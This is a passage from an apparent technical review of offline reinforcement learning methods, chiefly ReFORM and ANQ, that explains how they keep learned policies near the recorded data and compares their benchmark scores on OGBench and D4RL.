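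So even if the imitator produces out-of-distribution actions only 0.1% of the time, PLAS and *ReFORM* can do so more often. Choosing among $N$ samples limits the rate to about $N$ times the imitator's. *ReFORM* acknowledges that its policy inherits the imitator's errors. The method also trains a one-step copy of the imitating flow to save time, and the theorem doesn't cover any errors in that copy.

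### *ReFORM* on 40 tasks

The main test in *ReFORM* uses four simulated tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark: a large ant maze, moving one cube, moving two cubes, and manipulating several objects in a scene. Each task has five goals and two datasets, a "clean" one from an expert and a "noisy" one from a highly suboptimal policy.

The baselines were Flow Q-Learning (FQL) with three penalty weights, IFQL (a flow version of IDQL) and DSRL, which also chooses an imitator's noise but with a limit tuned by hand for each environment. Scores run from the lowest return of any method to the highest, over three seeds. Averaging them over the tasks gives:

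| Method | Clean data, 20 tasks | Noisy data, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *ReFORM* | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| FQL, tuned penalty | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, penalty ten times weaker | 26 | 70 |
| FQL, penalty ten times stronger | 34 | 7 |
| IFQL | 28 | 39 |

The three FQL rows show that tying a policy to the data can lower its score. On noisy data, the strong penalty keeps the policy close to bad behaviour, and making the penalty a hundred times weaker raises the score from 7 to 70. But the weak penalty does badly on clean data. *ReFORM* did well on both with the same main settings, which matters because a user who can't test a policy safely can't tune the penalty by trial and error.

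The baselines' settings came from the clean data, though, so the results on noisy data partly reflect how badly those settings transfer. *ReFORM* also has the best average in only four of the eight combinations of environment and dataset. DSRL beats it on the clean maze data, 82 to 71, and according to the paper, *ReFORM* learns more slowly from expert data because nothing pulls it towards the expert. On D4RL's six AntMaze datasets, *ReFORM* averages 81 and tuned FQL averages 84.

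*ReFORM* takes about 80 minutes per million training steps, compared with 40 for FQL, 35 for IFQL and 55 for DSRL. If FQL needs three runs to find a good penalty, it takes longer in total than one run of *ReFORM*.

In a two-dimensional toy problem, *ReFORM* reached the best corners of the imitator's support without leaving it. FQL left the support, and IFQL stayed close to plain imitation. The 40 main tasks have no such check, so we don't know how often the policies left the data there. Fukazawa and colleagues measured this for RADAC, which has no hard guarantee of staying inside the data.

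### Distance to the nearest recorded pair

Other methods avoid the imitator by using the recorded actions themselves. PRDC, the method of Ran and colleagues, penalises the policy for its distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair:

$$d(s,a) = \min_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in\mathcal{D}} \sqrt{\omega^2\|s-\hat s\|^2 + \|a-\hat a\|^2}$$

When the data has two modes, this penalty is high midway between them and low at each mode, the reverse of squared error. The nearest pair is allowed to come from a different state so that the policy can use a good action that wasn't tried in this exact state. The weight $\omega$ controls how different that state can be.

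In the worked example of the leaning robot, a torque of 0.05 at a lean of 2.5 degrees fell in a gap between torques near −0.4 and 0.4. With $\omega = 0.1$, the nearest pair in the data is a torque of 0.44 at 3 degrees, at a distance of 0.39. With $\omega = 0.001$, the nearest pair is a torque of 0.10 at 30 degrees, at a distance of 0.06, so the gap almost disappears. Ran and colleagues say that the trade-off needs careful balancing. The method also needs an extra search of the dataset for every action the policy proposes in training, which a plain imitation loss avoids.

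### Neighbourhoods that shrink around better actions

ANQ, the algorithm of Mao and colleagues (November 2025), searches for the best action near each recorded one. Let $A(s,a)$ be the recorded action's advantage. The actions allowed in the critic's target are

$$a + \delta, \qquad (s,a)\in\mathcal{D}, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\, e^{-\alpha A(s,a)}$$

This is anchor perturbation with a recorded action instead of the imitated anchor $b$ and a varying radius instead of $\Phi$. Recorded anchors avoid the imitator's errors and never lie in a gap in the data. But perturbing an anchor at the edge of the data can still move the action outside the data by up to the radius.

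Mao and colleagues make the radius largest around bad actions, where they want a wider search. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the radius is 0.04 for an advantage of 1 and 0.27 for an advantage of −1. In the ring-and-centre problem, an action on the ring's inner edge could reach the middle of the gap once its advantage fell below about −1.1. ANQ partly guards against this by using IQL's expectile loss, which favours the best of the adjusted actions. A shifted ring action therefore has much influence only if the critic rates it above the actions in the centre.

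The algorithm that Mao and colleagues actually run has no fixed radius. It trains a network to output $\delta$ by maximising

$$Q(s,a+\delta) - \lambda\, e^{\alpha A(s,a)}\,\|\delta\|$$

If the critic's slope is below $\lambda e^{\alpha A}$, the best adjustment is zero. Above that, the adjustment grows until the critic's values level off or the network reaches its output limit, which is twice the action range. The penalty therefore works more like a threshold on the critic's slope than a limit on how far an action can move, and a steep error in the critic could move an action a long way. When Mao and colleagues lowered $\lambda$, the critic's values rose and in some runs diverged.

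The finished policy can also choose actions outside the neighbourhoods. ANQ trains it with weighted squared error towards the adjusted actions, so it again averages between modes. If two modes at −1 and 1 are equally common in the data, and the better one, at 1, gets four times the weight of the other, the policy outputs 0.6, which is in the gap between them.

### ANQ's results, and where the strict methods lose

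Mao and colleagues compared methods on 15 locomotion and six AntMaze datasets from D4RL. These are average scores over five seeds:

| Method | Action used in the critic's target | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANQ | Adjusted recorded action | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| SPOT | Policy's action, with a density penalty on the policy | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| IQL | Recorded action | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| TD3+BC | Policy's action, with a squared-error penalty on the policy | 67.5 | 20.0 |
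| BCQ | Adjusted imitated action | 64.5 | 23.8 |

IQL falls furthest behind when good actions are rare in the data. On Hopper's random dataset, it scores 7.9, compared with 23.4 for SPOT and 31.1 for ANQ. On the three expert datasets, it scores within about two points of ANQ, presumably because the recorded actions leave little room for improvement.

In an ablation on 12 locomotion datasets, ANQ without its adjustment is essentially IQL and totals 719 points. Random adjustments lower the total to 657, and learned ones raise it to 875. Going slightly beyond the recorded actions clearly helps on these tasks if the critic determines the direction. BCQ's adjustments seem to matter less, since Mao and colleagues cite two later methods that dropped them without losing performance.

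A method called SVR, which lowers the critic's values outside the support, has a slightly higher locomotion total than ANQ, 1,200.5 to 1,194.5. An ANQ run takes only about two hours on one graphics card, similar to IQL and TD3+BC.

To test ANQ on noisy data, Mao and colleagues mixed random and expert transitions in varying proportions, keeping the total at about a million. ANQ generally beat IQL, SPOT and conservative Q-learning, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. On these mixtures, using smaller neighbourhoods around better actions worked better than using the same radius for every action.

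To test ANQ with limited data, they deleted random transitions from the AntMaze datasets. ANQ beat IQL and SPOT at nearly every level of deletion, and its lead again grew as the data became scarcer. They suggest that SPOT's density model gets worse with fewer examples, and that IQL has fewer good actions to copy. The comparison somewhat favours ANQ over IQL, because they tuned ANQ's $\lambda$ for the smaller datasets but left IQL at its recommended settings. They also found that ANQ needed large enough neighbourhoods to perform well, so its advantage with little data comes from going further beyond the recorded actions.
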